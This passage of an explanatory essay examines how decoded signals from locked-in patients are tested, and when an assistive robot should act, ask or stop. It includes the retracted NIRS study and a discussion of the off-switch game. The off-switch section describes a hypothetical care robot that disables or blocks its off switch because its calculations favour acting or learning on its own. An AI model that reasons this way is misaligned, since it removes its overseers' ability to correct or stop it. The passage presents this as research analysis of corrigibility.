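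The researchers then asked one of the five, a man, six questions about his own life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and a familiar place for the other. The people judging the scans didn't know the right answers. They identified five answers, all correct. On the sixth question, the scan showed almost no activity in the relevant areas, so they couldn't identify an answer.

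Guessing would get five out of five right 3.1% of the time. If the missing answer counts as an error, guessing would get at least five out of six right 10.9% of the time, which is not strong evidence. But the score leaves out some of the evidence. For each answer, the man had to produce one of two specific patterns of brain activity and keep returning to it during a scan, which he would be unlikely to do even once if he were not following the instructions.

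Failing the test in the scanner is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. The 49 others may have included people who were asleep, couldn't understand speech or couldn't keep an image in mind. The man answered questions about simple facts, so his answers don't show whether he could have weighed a decision about his treatment.

### The four patients and the shuffled labels

An fMRI scanner is impractical for daily conversation. In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and three colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that a portable method had worked for four people with ALS in the completely locked-in state. The method, near-infrared spectroscopy, shines light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen in the brain. The patients silently answered yes or no to simple questions, and the team reported accuracies above 70% during live use. Earlier attempts with scalp electrodes had failed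 in this state, and some researchers had concluded that completely locked-in patients could no longer control their brain activity at will.

Spüler, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen, where Birbaumer also worked, reanalysed the published recordings. For each day, he trained a classifier on nine tenths of the trials and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every trial had been tested once. The average accuracy was 49.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not differ significantly from chance on any of the 42 days. With that many tests at the usual 5% level, about two apparent successes would be expected by luck.

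The 2017 paper had also reported that the average brain responses to yes and no questions differed significantly. Spüler traced this result to how the team had averaged the data. For each of the 20 recording channels, all on the same head, the team averaged over all trials and then all sessions, which left 20 values for yes and 20 for no at each moment. They compared these with a t-test, in which a difference counts as significant if it is large relative to the spread among the values.

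The test assumes that the values are independent, but these were not, because the channels picked up much the same changes in blood flow. If blood oxygen were slightly higher during the yes trials by chance, nearly every channel would show the same small excess, and the test would treat one chance difference as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Similarly, weighing one person from each of two towns on 20 different scales would not show that people in one town are heavier, however closely the scales agreed.

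Spüler confirmed the fault with a permutation test. He shuffled the yes and no labels ten times and ran the original analysis on each shuffled version. A sound analysis at the 5% level would find a significant difference in about one shuffle out of 20, but the original analysis found one in all ten. When he instead averaged over channels first, which kept the variation between sessions, the difference was no longer significant for any patient. For patient B, the original method had given p-values below 0.0005 at some moments. With the corrected order, none was below 0.05, although the average responses were the same.

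The 2017 paper didn't give all its classifier settings and the team hadn't released all the data, so Spüler's reanalysis used a similar method rather than the same one. He could explain the faulty statistics but not the live accuracies above 70%. He also checked a rival claim by Guger and colleagues, who used scalp electrodes. He found that their result rested on ten trials and was not significantly better than chance. He concluded that there was no sound evidence of communication in the completely locked-in state, and suggested that slowed brain rhythms in these patients might mean their thinking was impaired.

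Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues published a rebuttal in April 2019. Two investigations found against them that year. Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer* lists the concerns of a University of Tübingen commission, which included selective use of data, missing data and undisclosed analysis scripts. In September, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), a German agency that had funded some of the research, announced its own findings. The DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) names both Birbaumer and Chaudhary as responsible.

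Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in “Brain Reading” Research* reports that the DFG found the researchers had not filmed the examinations in full, had not properly shown their analyses and had made false statements. An independent expert confirmed Spüler's findings. The agency barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three, and it recommended retracting both the 2017 paper and the rebuttal. Birbaumer stood by the studies. He said the team often had to stop filming to look after the patients, for example to suction saliva from their mouths, and that it had not uploaded recordings it considered unusable.

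*PLOS Biology* retracted both papers in December 2019. Birbaumer and the agency settled a legal dispute in March 2022. The settlement left the sanctions largely intact, according to DFG (2022). Research Professional News' *Eager to avoid “protracted legal dispute”, funder agrees to lift sanctions early* reports that the settlement shortened them.

The agency did not rule on whether the method could work. Spüler's reanalysis gives better evidence on that point. It found no usable difference between yes and no in the data that were supposed to demonstrate one. The reanalysis can't show that the four patients had nothing to say. Their families had been told that they could converse with the patients, and after the retraction had no reliable way to know whether any of the answers were real.

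### From matching tones to free spelling

The implant study of the locked-in man appeared on 22 March 2022, three days before the DFG committee approved the settlement. Chaudhary was again the first author and Birbaumer the last, with 11 others between them. The misconduct findings concerned different data and a different method, so they don't refute the implant study, but they are a good reason to look closely at how the team tested it.

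One day after surgery, Chaudhary and colleagues asked the man questions with known answers and told him to reply with the eye movements he had used before. The test failed because the neurons fired no differently for yes and no. The team moved to a cued task only months later, letting him hear the neurons' firing rate as a tone and asking him to match a high or low target.

Each day began with ten minutes of rest, which the researchers used to choose neurons and set thresholds. They then ran blocks of usually 20 targets, ten high and ten low in mixed order, and adjusted the settings between blocks. If the participant matched the target in 80% of trials, they usually went on to spelling. In the 281 blocks just before spelling, he got 4,936 of 5,700 trials right, or 86.6%.

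Guessing can't explain this, even allowing for retries. If each of the 1,176 tone-matching sessions had been a block of 20 guesses, about seven would have reached 80% correct, but the researchers went on to spelling on 107 of 135 days.

The 86.6% figure probably overstates how well he controlled the tone in general. It comes from the blocks that led to spelling, and the researchers mostly went on to spelling because a block had gone well. They sometimes went on even when he missed the 80% pass mark, which happened in 17.1% of the final sessions before spelling. His lowest score was 50%, which is what guessing would give.

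His eye movements show why a significant difference may have no practical use. After he could no longer use the eye-movement system, the researchers found that his eye signals for yes and no still differed on average. But the difference appeared only over tens of trials, and not reliably from one session to the next, so nobody could have used it to read a single answer. The researchers acknowledge that more sensitive measurements might have found some remaining muscle control, in which case he would not have been completely locked in by the strictest definition.

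Matching a tone is also simpler than spelling. Each letter takes several yes/no decisions, because the software reads out groups of letters and then the letters in the chosen group. If a letter takes five decisions and each is right 86.6% of the time, all five will be right only about 49% of the time. He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them. Higher scores on the tones went with more intelligible spelling, but the correlation was only 0.28 (1 would be perfect). A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because most of the low-scoring blocks never led to spelling.

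The researchers used copy spelling on the first three days with the speller, and the man correctly spelled his own name, his son's and his wife's. Later they relied on the tones to decide whether he was ready. Asking for one new word at the start of each day would have taken several minutes at his speed, but would have tested every step from hearing a word to spelling it.

### What does a readable message prove?

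On day 253, the man spelled "gulaschsuppe und dann erbsensuppe" (goulash soup and then pea soup). Random selections from a 30-option speller would almost never produce such a long, readable message, so it is strong evidence that the letters were not random. The experimenters set the thresholds before a block and did not hold his hand, so they had far less opportunity than a facilitator to steer individual letters.

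Shorter and more garbled messages are weaker evidence because the reader has to supply some of the meaning. Three of the researchers, including Chaudhary, rated the text. They counted a phrase with misspelled or incomplete words as intelligible if the family or an experimenter had identified and agreed on its meaning. Raters who know the patient and hope he is communicating may find words in a string that a stranger would consider noise.

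A permutation test could have measured this. The researchers could shuffle the man's yes and no decisions, run them through the same speller, and mix the resulting strings with his real ones. Raters who didn't know which were which would then judge them all. The share of shuffled strings they called intelligible would be the chance level for intelligibility, just as 50% is the chance level for yes/no answers.

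Word prediction would also make readable text less impressive. If he selects "gula" and the software offers "gulaschsuppe", eight of the 12 letters come from a dictionary. Chaudhary and colleagues write that he could select words as well as letters, and on day 183 he spelled "turn on word recognition", which suggests that the speller had such a feature and that it was off then. They don't report which parts of the quoted messages he spelled and which he accepted as whole words. But a dictionary would not have offered "jetwzt" for "jetzt" (now) or "baubch" for "bauch" (stomach), so he probably spelled those words letter by letter. The software logged its decisions and settings, so someone outside the team could check each message for predicted words.

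Even when a message clearly came from him, one wrong letter could change its meaning. He asked for "kein shirt aber socken" (no shirt but socks). Without the k, "kein" becomes "ein" (a), and he would seem to be asking for a shirt. The word "aber" (but) would then look odd, but a carer in a hurry might not ask him again.

Repeated requests give some protection against decoding errors. On day 251 he asked for the head of his bed to be very high from then on, and on day 461 he asked for it to be right up whenever visitors came. An error is unlikely to produce nearly the same request in different words seven months later. This check doesn't help with something he wanted only once.

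The team also had evidence from before he lost his eye movements. He had used the same speller with his eyes, so they knew he understood it. He had also used eye movements to consent to the operation, and a family court judge reviewed this consent and visited him before allowing the surgery. If a patient is likely to lose her last reliable movement, examiners can compare her decoded answers with her eye-movement answers while she can still give both. The result may not hold years later, but it shows that the decoder worked at least once on messages she could confirm.

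### From prompted sentences to conversation

Cued tests don't show how well a decoder will do when the person chooses the words. Only someone who can still give feedback can help measure that difference. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published the study of the speech implant used at home. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies the implant's user as Casey Harrell, who rates his own sentences. An earlier study of typing with implants, *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, had also measured day-to-day communication separately from performance in a more rigorous test.

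When Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, the best decoder got 99.2% of words right. At home, he rated 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct. These percentages look similar, but they measure different things. The 92% is the sum of three groups that Card and colleagues report:

| Harrell's rating of 183,060 sentences at home | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct as decoded | 53.3% |
| Correct after he repaired them | 12.9% |
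| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect (the remainder) | 7.7% |

Harrell told Card and colleagues, according to the study's supplement, that he calls a sentence "mostly correct" if at least two thirds of it is right. He gave that rating to "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Nobody else could tell from the screen which part was wrong. The implant's language model nearly always produces real words, so readable text is much weaker evidence here than it was for the locked-in man's letters.

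Comparing the prompted and home results requires converting word accuracy into sentence accuracy. Harrell's sentences at home averaged 10.7 words. If 99.2% of words were right and errors were independent, about 92% of sentences of that length would be completely right. (The home rating is the same number by coincidence.) At home, 53.3% of sentences were completely right.

Much of this gap probably comes from how he spoke. When he tried to use his voice in the prompted task, accuracy was above 99% at about 31 words a minute. At home he came to prefer moving his face without making sound, which was faster and tired him less. In prompted tests of this silent speech, accuracy was 96.5% at about 50 words a minute. At that accuracy, about 68% of 10.7-word sentences would be completely right.

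The remaining 15 points or so have several possible causes. The home figure covers the whole period, including months with older decoders and a software fault that the team fixed on day 412, whereas the 99.2% comes from the newest decoder. Card and colleagues also found that accuracy varied with tiredness and topic. This conversion is rough because errors tend to cluster and sentences vary in length, but both would raise the expected share of perfect sentences, so they don't explain the shortfall.

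The decoder may be particularly weak on short messages. Harrell observed that it did worse on sentences of about three words or fewer, because it had less context. Requests such as "stop" or "too hot" are often this short. He also suspected that most of the completely wrong sentences came from his repeated attempts to get one exact word. If so, they would make the decoder look worse than it was in ordinary conversation.

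The participant's ratings have no independent check. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee asked whether the team had measured their accuracy. The researchers replied that they had no record of what the participant meant to say and couldn't reasonably ask him about every imperfect sentence. They had told him that careless ratings could make the decoder worse, because it learned from the sentences he marked correct. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button less than 1% of the time.

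Another referee noticed that a chart seemed to include sentences decoded while Harrell was asleep. The researchers confirmed that the decoder sometimes detected speech while he slept and produced nonsense. They counted 3,714 "sentences" from times when the eye tracker had not detected him for at least two minutes, compared with 139,364 from when he was alert. Some of the 3,714 may have been real speech, because Harrell said he sometimes moved his chair out of the tracker's range.

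If a patient can't rate the decoder's output, examiners could leave it running while she sleeps and count the messages it produces. They would use a separate measure to confirm that she is asleep. She isn't trying to send any messages, so every one is an error, and the examiners can tell this without an answer from her.

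## When should a system act on its guess, and when should it ask?

Once a decoder has passed its tests, somebody has to decide when it should act on its best guess, when it should ask the person first, and when it should do nothing. This decision should not rest on the decoder's average accuracy alone, because an average can hide the errors that matter most.

Suppose a woman chooses among 20 requests and makes each equally often. Her decoder recognises 18 of them perfectly but can't tell "water" from "painkillers", so when she wants either, it picks one of the two at random. Its average accuracy is 95%, but it is right only half the time when she wants painkillers.

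Reading her signal again doesn't help, because any given sequence of outputs is equally likely whether she wants water or painkillers. Even a hundred readings wouldn't change the odds between the two. A different decoder might also score 95% but spread its errors evenly over all the wrong requests. If those errors are independent, combining five readings brings its error rate below 0.2%.

### The hardest pair to tell apart

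Kim and colleagues built a theory around this difference. It starts from the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each goal and a column for each output. The entry Cᵢₘ is the probability that the decoder outputs m when the goal is i. In the first decoder's matrix, the rows for water and painkillers are identical.

They measure how far apart two rows are by their Chernoff information. If a reading arrives at every step, it is:

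Γᵢⱼ = −log [ smallest value, for s between 0 and 1, of Σₘ Cᵢₘ^(1−s) × Cⱼₘ^s ]

The sum measures how much the two rows overlap, and s sets the weight of each row. If the rows are identical, the overlap is 1 for every s, and Γ is 0. If the rows have no output in common, the overlap is 0, Γ is infinite, and one reading is enough to tell the rows apart.

For the tea-and-water decoder that is right 70% of the time, the rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and the smallest overlap is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.917. If both drinks are equally probable at the start, the probability that the robot's best guess is still wrong after t independent readings is at most 0.917 to the power t. This limit is very loose for the first few readings, but it falls to about 1.3% after 50. The limits for all readings, continued indefinitely, add up to about 11, so a robot that always pursues the most probable drink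 will spend at most 11 steps on the wrong one, on average, however long it runs.

Regret therefore stops growing if every pair of rows differs, but grows for as long as the robot runs if two rows are identical. Kim and colleagues proved that with K equally probable goals, two of which share a row, any method of guessing is wrong at least 1/K of the time. With 20 goals, that is at least 30 wrong guesses in 600 steps and 60 in 1,200. Whether regret stops growing depends on the pair with the smallest Γ, not on average accuracy.

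This result is about the long run. Over a 600-step task, a decoder that makes 60 wrong steps before it settles does worse than one that can't separate a pair but makes only 30 wrong steps. For a robot that takes a few seconds to fetch a cup, a pair that is very hard to separate is about as bad as one that is impossible to separate.

### Two decoders with the same accuracy

To isolate the effect, Kim and colleagues built five artificial decoders for four goals, all exactly 50% accurate, and made one pair of goals progressively harder to separate. They measured regret as extra distance from the target, summed over 600 steps of a simulated reaching task. Regret rose from 22.7 to 162.6 as the pair became harder to separate.

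They also give an example from real EEG recordings of a person imagining one of four movements. Two decoders each got 20 of 57 validation trials right (35.1%). From their confusion matrices, the theory predicted more regret for the second decoder, whose worst pair of movements was harder to tell apart. When the researchers simulated control using each decoder's results from a later session, regret was 11.3 for the first and 108.8 for the second, a 9.6-fold difference.

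The example is less striking than it looks, because the two decoders were no longer equally accurate when the regret arose. In the later session, the first was 48.3% accurate and the second 34.7%. Their equal validation scores may have been a coincidence, since there were about 14 validation trials per movement. Kim and colleagues offer the pair only as an illustration.

Their broader comparisons are better evidence. Among 17 decoders that classified photographs by different features, such as colour or texture, their measure explained 89% of the variation in regret, while accuracy explained 70%. In 39 pairs of these decoders with nearly equal accuracy, their measure identified the one with less regret 77% of the time. It did about as well with recordings of hand movements from four kinds of sensor.

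When all the decoders used the same kind of signal, the advantage mostly disappeared. In EEG recordings from 46 people, the measure identified the better of two equally accurate decoders only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With muscle signals alone, accuracy was the better predictor. That test had only 35 trials for 23 movements, so many rows of the matrix were identical.

An engineer comparing decoders for a single implant may therefore do about as well by choosing the more accurate one. She should still look at the confusion matrix, because she couldn't learn from any ranking of decoders that the patient can't ask for painkillers.

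The theory requires a known confusion matrix, which in practice comes from cued trials and goes out of date when the signal changes. It also assumes that the system's actions don't affect the signal, which is false if the woman sees the robot reach for the wrong cup and reacts. This assumption excludes asking, because a question is meant to produce a new signal. The answer to "Are you in pain?" might distinguish two requests that can't be told apart by reading the original signal again, however many times the system does so.

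### Act, ask or stop

Suppose a care robot could turn the woman onto her side. Doing so is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and the robot's software gives a probability of 0.6 that she does. Leaving her as she is counts as 0. If the robot can ask her first and she always answers correctly, it turns her only when she wants it:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Stop: 0
- Ask: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

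Now suppose the decoder misreads her reply with probability e. Some of the time the robot fails to turn her when she wants it, and some of the time it turns her when she doesn't:

Ask: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

When a right action gains as much as a wrong one loses, asking is better than acting only if the decoder misreads replies less often than the robot guesses wrong. Here the robot's guess has a 0.4 probability of being wrong, so asking is better only while e, the probability that the decoder misreads a reply, is below 0.4.

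The locked-in man's speller misread about 13.4% of his cued tones. With that error rate, the best choice depends on how sure the software is and what a mistake would cost:

| Probability that she wants it | Loss if she doesn't | Act | Stop | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | −1 | 0 | 6.5 |

In the second row, the robot does slightly better by going ahead, because asking is more likely to introduce an error than to catch one. In the third row, the robot has the same guess and the same confidence, but asking is by far the best choice. If the robot used a single confidence threshold for every action, it would choose wrongly in one of these cases.

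The table leaves out the effort of answering. If a person takes a minute to choose a letter, each question takes time she could have used to say something else. Doing nothing can also harm her. If she needs saliva cleared from her airway, it may be the worst of the three options, so it is dangerous for a designer to make "no action" the default whenever she gives no answer.

The calculation also depends on the software's confidence being accurate. In the joystick example, the software computed a probability of 0.98 when the true figure was 0.73. At 0.98, with gains and losses of 10, asking through a channel that misreads 13.4% of replies appears to be worth less than acting. At 0.73, acting is worth 4.6 and asking 6.0. Overconfident software therefore makes more mistakes and asks fewer of the questions that would reveal them.

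If the channel is very unreliable, with e at 0.45, the probability that she wants to be turned is still 55% after the decoder reads "no". A robot that only maximises expected value would therefore turn her after reading a refusal. A designer can forbid this by making "no" a command that the robot must obey, whatever its software calculates. Under that rule, asking is worth 1.5 and acting without asking is worth 2, so asking with this protection lowers the expected value by half a point in this example. That loss seems small enough to accept, given that the 0.6 and the 0.45 are themselves estimates.

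### Twenty questions with wrong answers

A single yes/no question can confirm or reject one guess, but finding out what someone wants to say takes many. In *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems*, Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary (2018) adapted the parlour game in which one player has 20 yes/no questions to identify what the other is thinking of. They treat a misread answer as a lie, following a mathematical version of the game in which the answerer may sometimes lie.

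Their software keeps a score for each sentence the patient might have in mind. After each answer, it raises the scores of the sentences that fit and lowers the others, but never rules one out because of a single answer. It then picks the question that splits the leading candidates most evenly, because the answer to that question is expected to be the most informative.

In simulations with 91 sentences, the software's three best guesses included the right sentence about 40% of the time when the decoder read 70% of answers correctly. Three random guesses would include it about 3% of the time. The 70% figure came from the near-infrared method whose main paper *PLOS Biology* later retracted, but the simulation applies to any channel with that accuracy.

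The result isn't better because each answer carries so little information. A reliable yes/no answer can carry one bit, so 20 of them could distinguish more than a million sentences. If the decoder misreads 30% of answers, each carries at most 0.12 bits, and 20 carry at most about 2.4. Singling out one sentence from 91 takes 6.5 bits. At one answer every 20 seconds, 20 answers would take the patient nearly seven minutes.

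She would then still have to use the channel that made the 20 questions necessary to say which of the three guesses was right. Tonin and colleagues tested the game on a website with healthy volunteers, who could answer by clicking. When the volunteer's sentence was in the database, the software found it in 66% of games. In half of all games the sentence wasn't in the database, so the software couldn't have found it however many questions it asked.

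### A robot with an off switch

A good question is useful because the answer depends on what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

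*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps the same three choices but makes the main assumption explicit by adding a first move, in which chance sets the value of the action and only the human learns it. The action must be good for her if she lets the robot continue and bad for her if she presses the switch, in which case a robot whose goal is to serve her interests does better by stopping.

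Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait as the value of waiting minus the value of its next best option. In the example of turning the woman over, the incentive is 6 − 2 = 4. They proved that if the human always chooses correctly, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is not certain whether the action is good or bad, even if the robot is 99% sure that it is good.

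A switch that went off at random would give the robot no reason to leave it alone. If lightning tripped it half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better by disabling the switch and acting. The robot gains from leaving the switch alone only if a press is evidence about what the human wants.

People make mistakes, so a press is imperfect evidence. For a robot whose beliefs about the value of the action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived:

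incentive to wait = σ² × (average slope of her decision) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

The slope is how quickly the probability that she allows an action rises as the action gets better for her. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions track her interests. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks, and even rare mistakes can make waiting worse than acting. If it is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if she never makes a mistake.

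They consider this reasonable in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, who can reason as well as anyone. But the formula doesn't separate these cases. If a decoder often misreads a competent woman's "stop", the replies the robot receives from her may be as unreliable as the toddler's, and a robot that follows the formula will give them less weight. Engineers should instead improve the decoder or find her another signal.

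A decoder's misreadings may also do more harm than the human errors in their model. The modeled human is noisily rational, so she rarely errs when an action would be very good or very bad for her. But there is no reason to expect a decoder to misread "no" less often when the question is about surgery than when it is about a pillow.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. When it was more uncertain than that, it deferred more but chose worse, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The same trade-off applies when an AI assistant decides whether to ask a clarifying question.

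### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot gets new information only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources could change the result, because the robot might then disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and decide for itself.

Suppose the care robot can block its off switch and watch the woman for longer, after which it would still be wrong about her wishes 5% of the time. Watching is then worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, and asking her through a decoder that misreads 13.4% of replies is worth 4.7, so a robot that compares only these values would block the switch.

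The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. A robot that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to defer only while it can still learn from the human's decision. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has that reason to let the human switch it off. If it can predict this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it can act on what it learns later.

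Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute with an example about office supplies, adapted here to drinks. The woman stops the robot as it brings tea, and it now thinks she is equally likely to want water or juice. If it picks one, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets her switch it off and a carer takes over, she will probably get the drink she wants, so giving way seems better than guessing. But by its own standard, the robot would do better still if it refused to be switched off, found out which drink she wants, and brought her that.

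If the robot correctly learns what the person wants, she at least gets her drink. But its rule for inferring wishes from her behaviour may be wrong. If the rule counts a habit she is trying to break, such as drinking tea, as a wish, more afternoons of data only increase the robot's confidence that she wants tea. When she tells it to stop, it can attribute the command to a decoder error.

*Problem of fully updated deference* considers several repairs:

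- The designers could make the robot believe that it can't learn her wishes by observing her. Then her pressing the switch tells it nothing either, so it has no reason to defer.
- They could give it doubts that no evidence can resolve. It would then average over the possibilities and act on the average, much as if it had a fixed goal.
- They could try to build in the belief that its own conclusions will be wrong however much it learns, and that the human would do better. The essay considers this worth researching but doesn't know how to do it, because the robot would normally use any evidence of a flaw to correct its conclusions and then trust the corrected version.

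Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, gave several replies to the objection, according to Astral Codex Ten. One is that giving a machine a method for learning what people want is real progress, just as writing a correct algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute published the objection, agreed that building a machine that has the right goals helps, but denied that this makes a machine with the wrong method any easier to switch off.

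Russell also maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. It would start with weak assumptions about what they want and become more certain only gradually. This is a good answer if those assumptions don't rule out the truth. It doesn't help in the tea example, because the rule excludes the possibility that a person reaches for something she doesn't want, so no evidence can restore it.

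The objection seems weaker for the everyday wishes that assistive devices deal with. It assumes a fixed set of values that a machine could finish learning, but whether the woman wants water this afternoon is a new fact each day. Her answer can add to the record of past afternoons, and it loses this value only if the robot has a better source for the same fact or wrongly calculates that it does. Today's spellers also don't plan ways to keep themselves running. The version of this problem that a patient could face now is a setting that skips confirmation when the software's confidence is high.

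### Confirming through the same electrodes

Many interfaces ask the user to confirm a choice before acting on it. If the same decoder reads both the choice and the confirmation, how much the confirmation helps depends on whether the decoder tends to misread both together.

On day 253 the locked-in man spelled, in English, "is it easy back once confirmation". Chaudhary and colleagues quote this as one of his suggestions for improving the speller but don't explain it. He may have meant that the speller was making him confirm each letter more than once and he wanted to go back to a single confirmation.

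Suppose a speller required two yeses for each letter, and each reading was wrong 13.4% of the time. If the errors are independent, a letter the user doesn't want gets through only when the decoder misreads him twice, which happens 1.8% of the time. But a letter he does want needs two correct readings, so the speller would reject a quarter of his correct choices, compared with 13.4% if it asked once. Since he types only about one character a minute, he might reasonably prefer a few more wrong letters to the extra rejections.

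His errors probably weren't independent. Chaudhary and colleagues report that his neurons' firing rates varied so much within a day that they had to recalibrate by hand. If the firing rate drifts upwards after a recalibration, the decoder becomes more likely to output yes to every question, including "are you sure?". Suppose that for 5% of the time the decoder outputs yes whatever he does, and that his other errors are independent and the total error rate stays at 13.4%. A wrong letter then passes both checks 5.7% of the time, about three times as often as it would if all his errors were independent.

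A better confirmation would require the opposite signal. After a yes to "Do you want A?", the speller could ask "Shall I delete A?" and keep the letter only if the answer is no. A decoder stuck on yes would then delete every letter, which would be a nuisance but would make the fault obvious. The patient would have to keep track of which question he was answering, so examiners should check that the reversed question doesn't cause more errors than it prevents.

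The man's speller already had a simpler safeguard. He had to hold his firing rate above one threshold for about half a second to say yes, or below another to say no. If he did neither in time, the software recorded a time-out instead of choosing the more probable answer. This protects against weak or unsteady signals, but not against a strong signal that has drifted.

The 80% pass mark for moving on to spelling was a safeguard applied to whole sessions. *A dataset of EEG and EOG from an auditory EOG-based communication system* describes a similar rule, with a 75% threshold, for an earlier system that used eye movements. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, 2024) adds that the 80% rule also spared the man frustration.

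On the 28 days when he fell short, the researchers didn't attempt spelling. That may have been right, since each letter takes several decisions. But at 75% accuracy, asking him one question about being turned over would still have been worth 3.5 by the earlier arithmetic, compared with 2 for acting on a guess. On such days, carers could instead ask the one or two questions that matter most, such as whether he is in pain.

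### The brain's response to a mistake

A check is more useful if it depends on a different signal from the one that produced the choice. When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, EEG recordings often show a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. The response requires no deliberate effort, so an interface could show or speak its choice and cancel it if the response appears.

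The value of such a veto depends on how often the decoder is wrong. Suppose a detector finds the response after 80% of wrong choices and falsely reports it after 10% of right ones. If the decoder gets 10 of 100 letters wrong, the detector cancels eight of them and nine of the 90 correct letters. Of the 83 that remain, two are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the decoder gets only two of 100 letters wrong, the detector cancels about six correct letters for every wrong one.

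The detector may work better as a reason to ask than as a veto. In the first case, it would raise 17 alarms, and the speller could ask for confirmation only after an alarm. If the speller misreads 13.4% of the replies, independently of the alarms, about three wrong letters get through and about one correct letter is lost. Asking about all 100 letters would let through only one wrong letter but lose 12 correct ones, and the user would answer nearly six times as many questions.

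The response comes after the person has seen or heard the choice, so the system has to wait before doing anything irreversible. It also depends on the person recognising the mistake, and it may appear when a correct result surprises her. Examiners can measure the detector's errors in a cued task by making the interface choose wrongly on purpose in some trials. Because they know which choices were wrong, they can count the mistakes the detector misses and its false alarms.

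## What happens when a system optimises a mistaken reading of the goal?

A system that estimates what a person wants can use those estimates to predict her choices or to search for the action with the highest estimate. An error that does little harm in prediction can do much more in the search, because the search tends to find actions that the system has overrated. The harm can increase even if the person, the data and the errors stay the same.

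### A hundred ways to arrange a bed

Suppose a care robot can arrange a woman's bed and pillows in 100 ways. The true values of these arrangements to her follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The robot estimates each value from past data, with errors that follow the same curve and are independent of the true values.

If a carer picks the arrangement and the software only predicts how comfortable the woman will be, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out over time. If the robot picks the arrangement with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 3.5, but the arrangement's true value will average only about 1.8.

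Each estimate is a value plus an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.51 × 1.41 is about 3.5. Values and errors vary equally, so on average each makes up half of any estimate:

expected true value = estimate × 1 / (1 + 1) ≈ 1.8

The best of the 100 arrangements is worth 2.5 on average, so the regret is about 0.7. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with describing this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its data.

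Halving every estimate would remove the bias, but the robot would still pick the same arrangement because the order doesn't change, and with these data it has no better choice. The correction matters when the robot has to decide whether to move her at all. If being moved makes her worse off by 2, the uncorrected estimate predicts a net gain of 1.5, but on average the move results in a net loss of 0.2. *Valuing Winners* shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as an accurate value for the winner or the least regret.

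### More options and heavier tails

The highest estimate becomes more exaggerated as the number of options grows. Whether the person still benefits depends on how often very large errors occur. An error distribution has a heavy tail if extreme errors are rare but still far more common than in a bell curve. A sensor that occasionally misplaces a decimal point might produce such errors.

The table compares bell-curve errors with errors from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The true values follow a bell curve in both cases.

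| Number of options | Bell-curve errors: highest estimate | Its true value | Heavy-tailed errors: highest estimate | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17.5 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 80.8 | 0.06 |

With bell-curve errors, the woman keeps gaining from a wider search, though only half as much as the software predicts. With heavy-tailed errors, a search through a million options leaves her hardly better off than a random choice. In that case, an option estimated at 3 is worth about 1.5 on average, but one estimated at 10 is worth only about 0.4. A true value near 10 is practically impossible, so an estimate that high almost certainly contains a large error.

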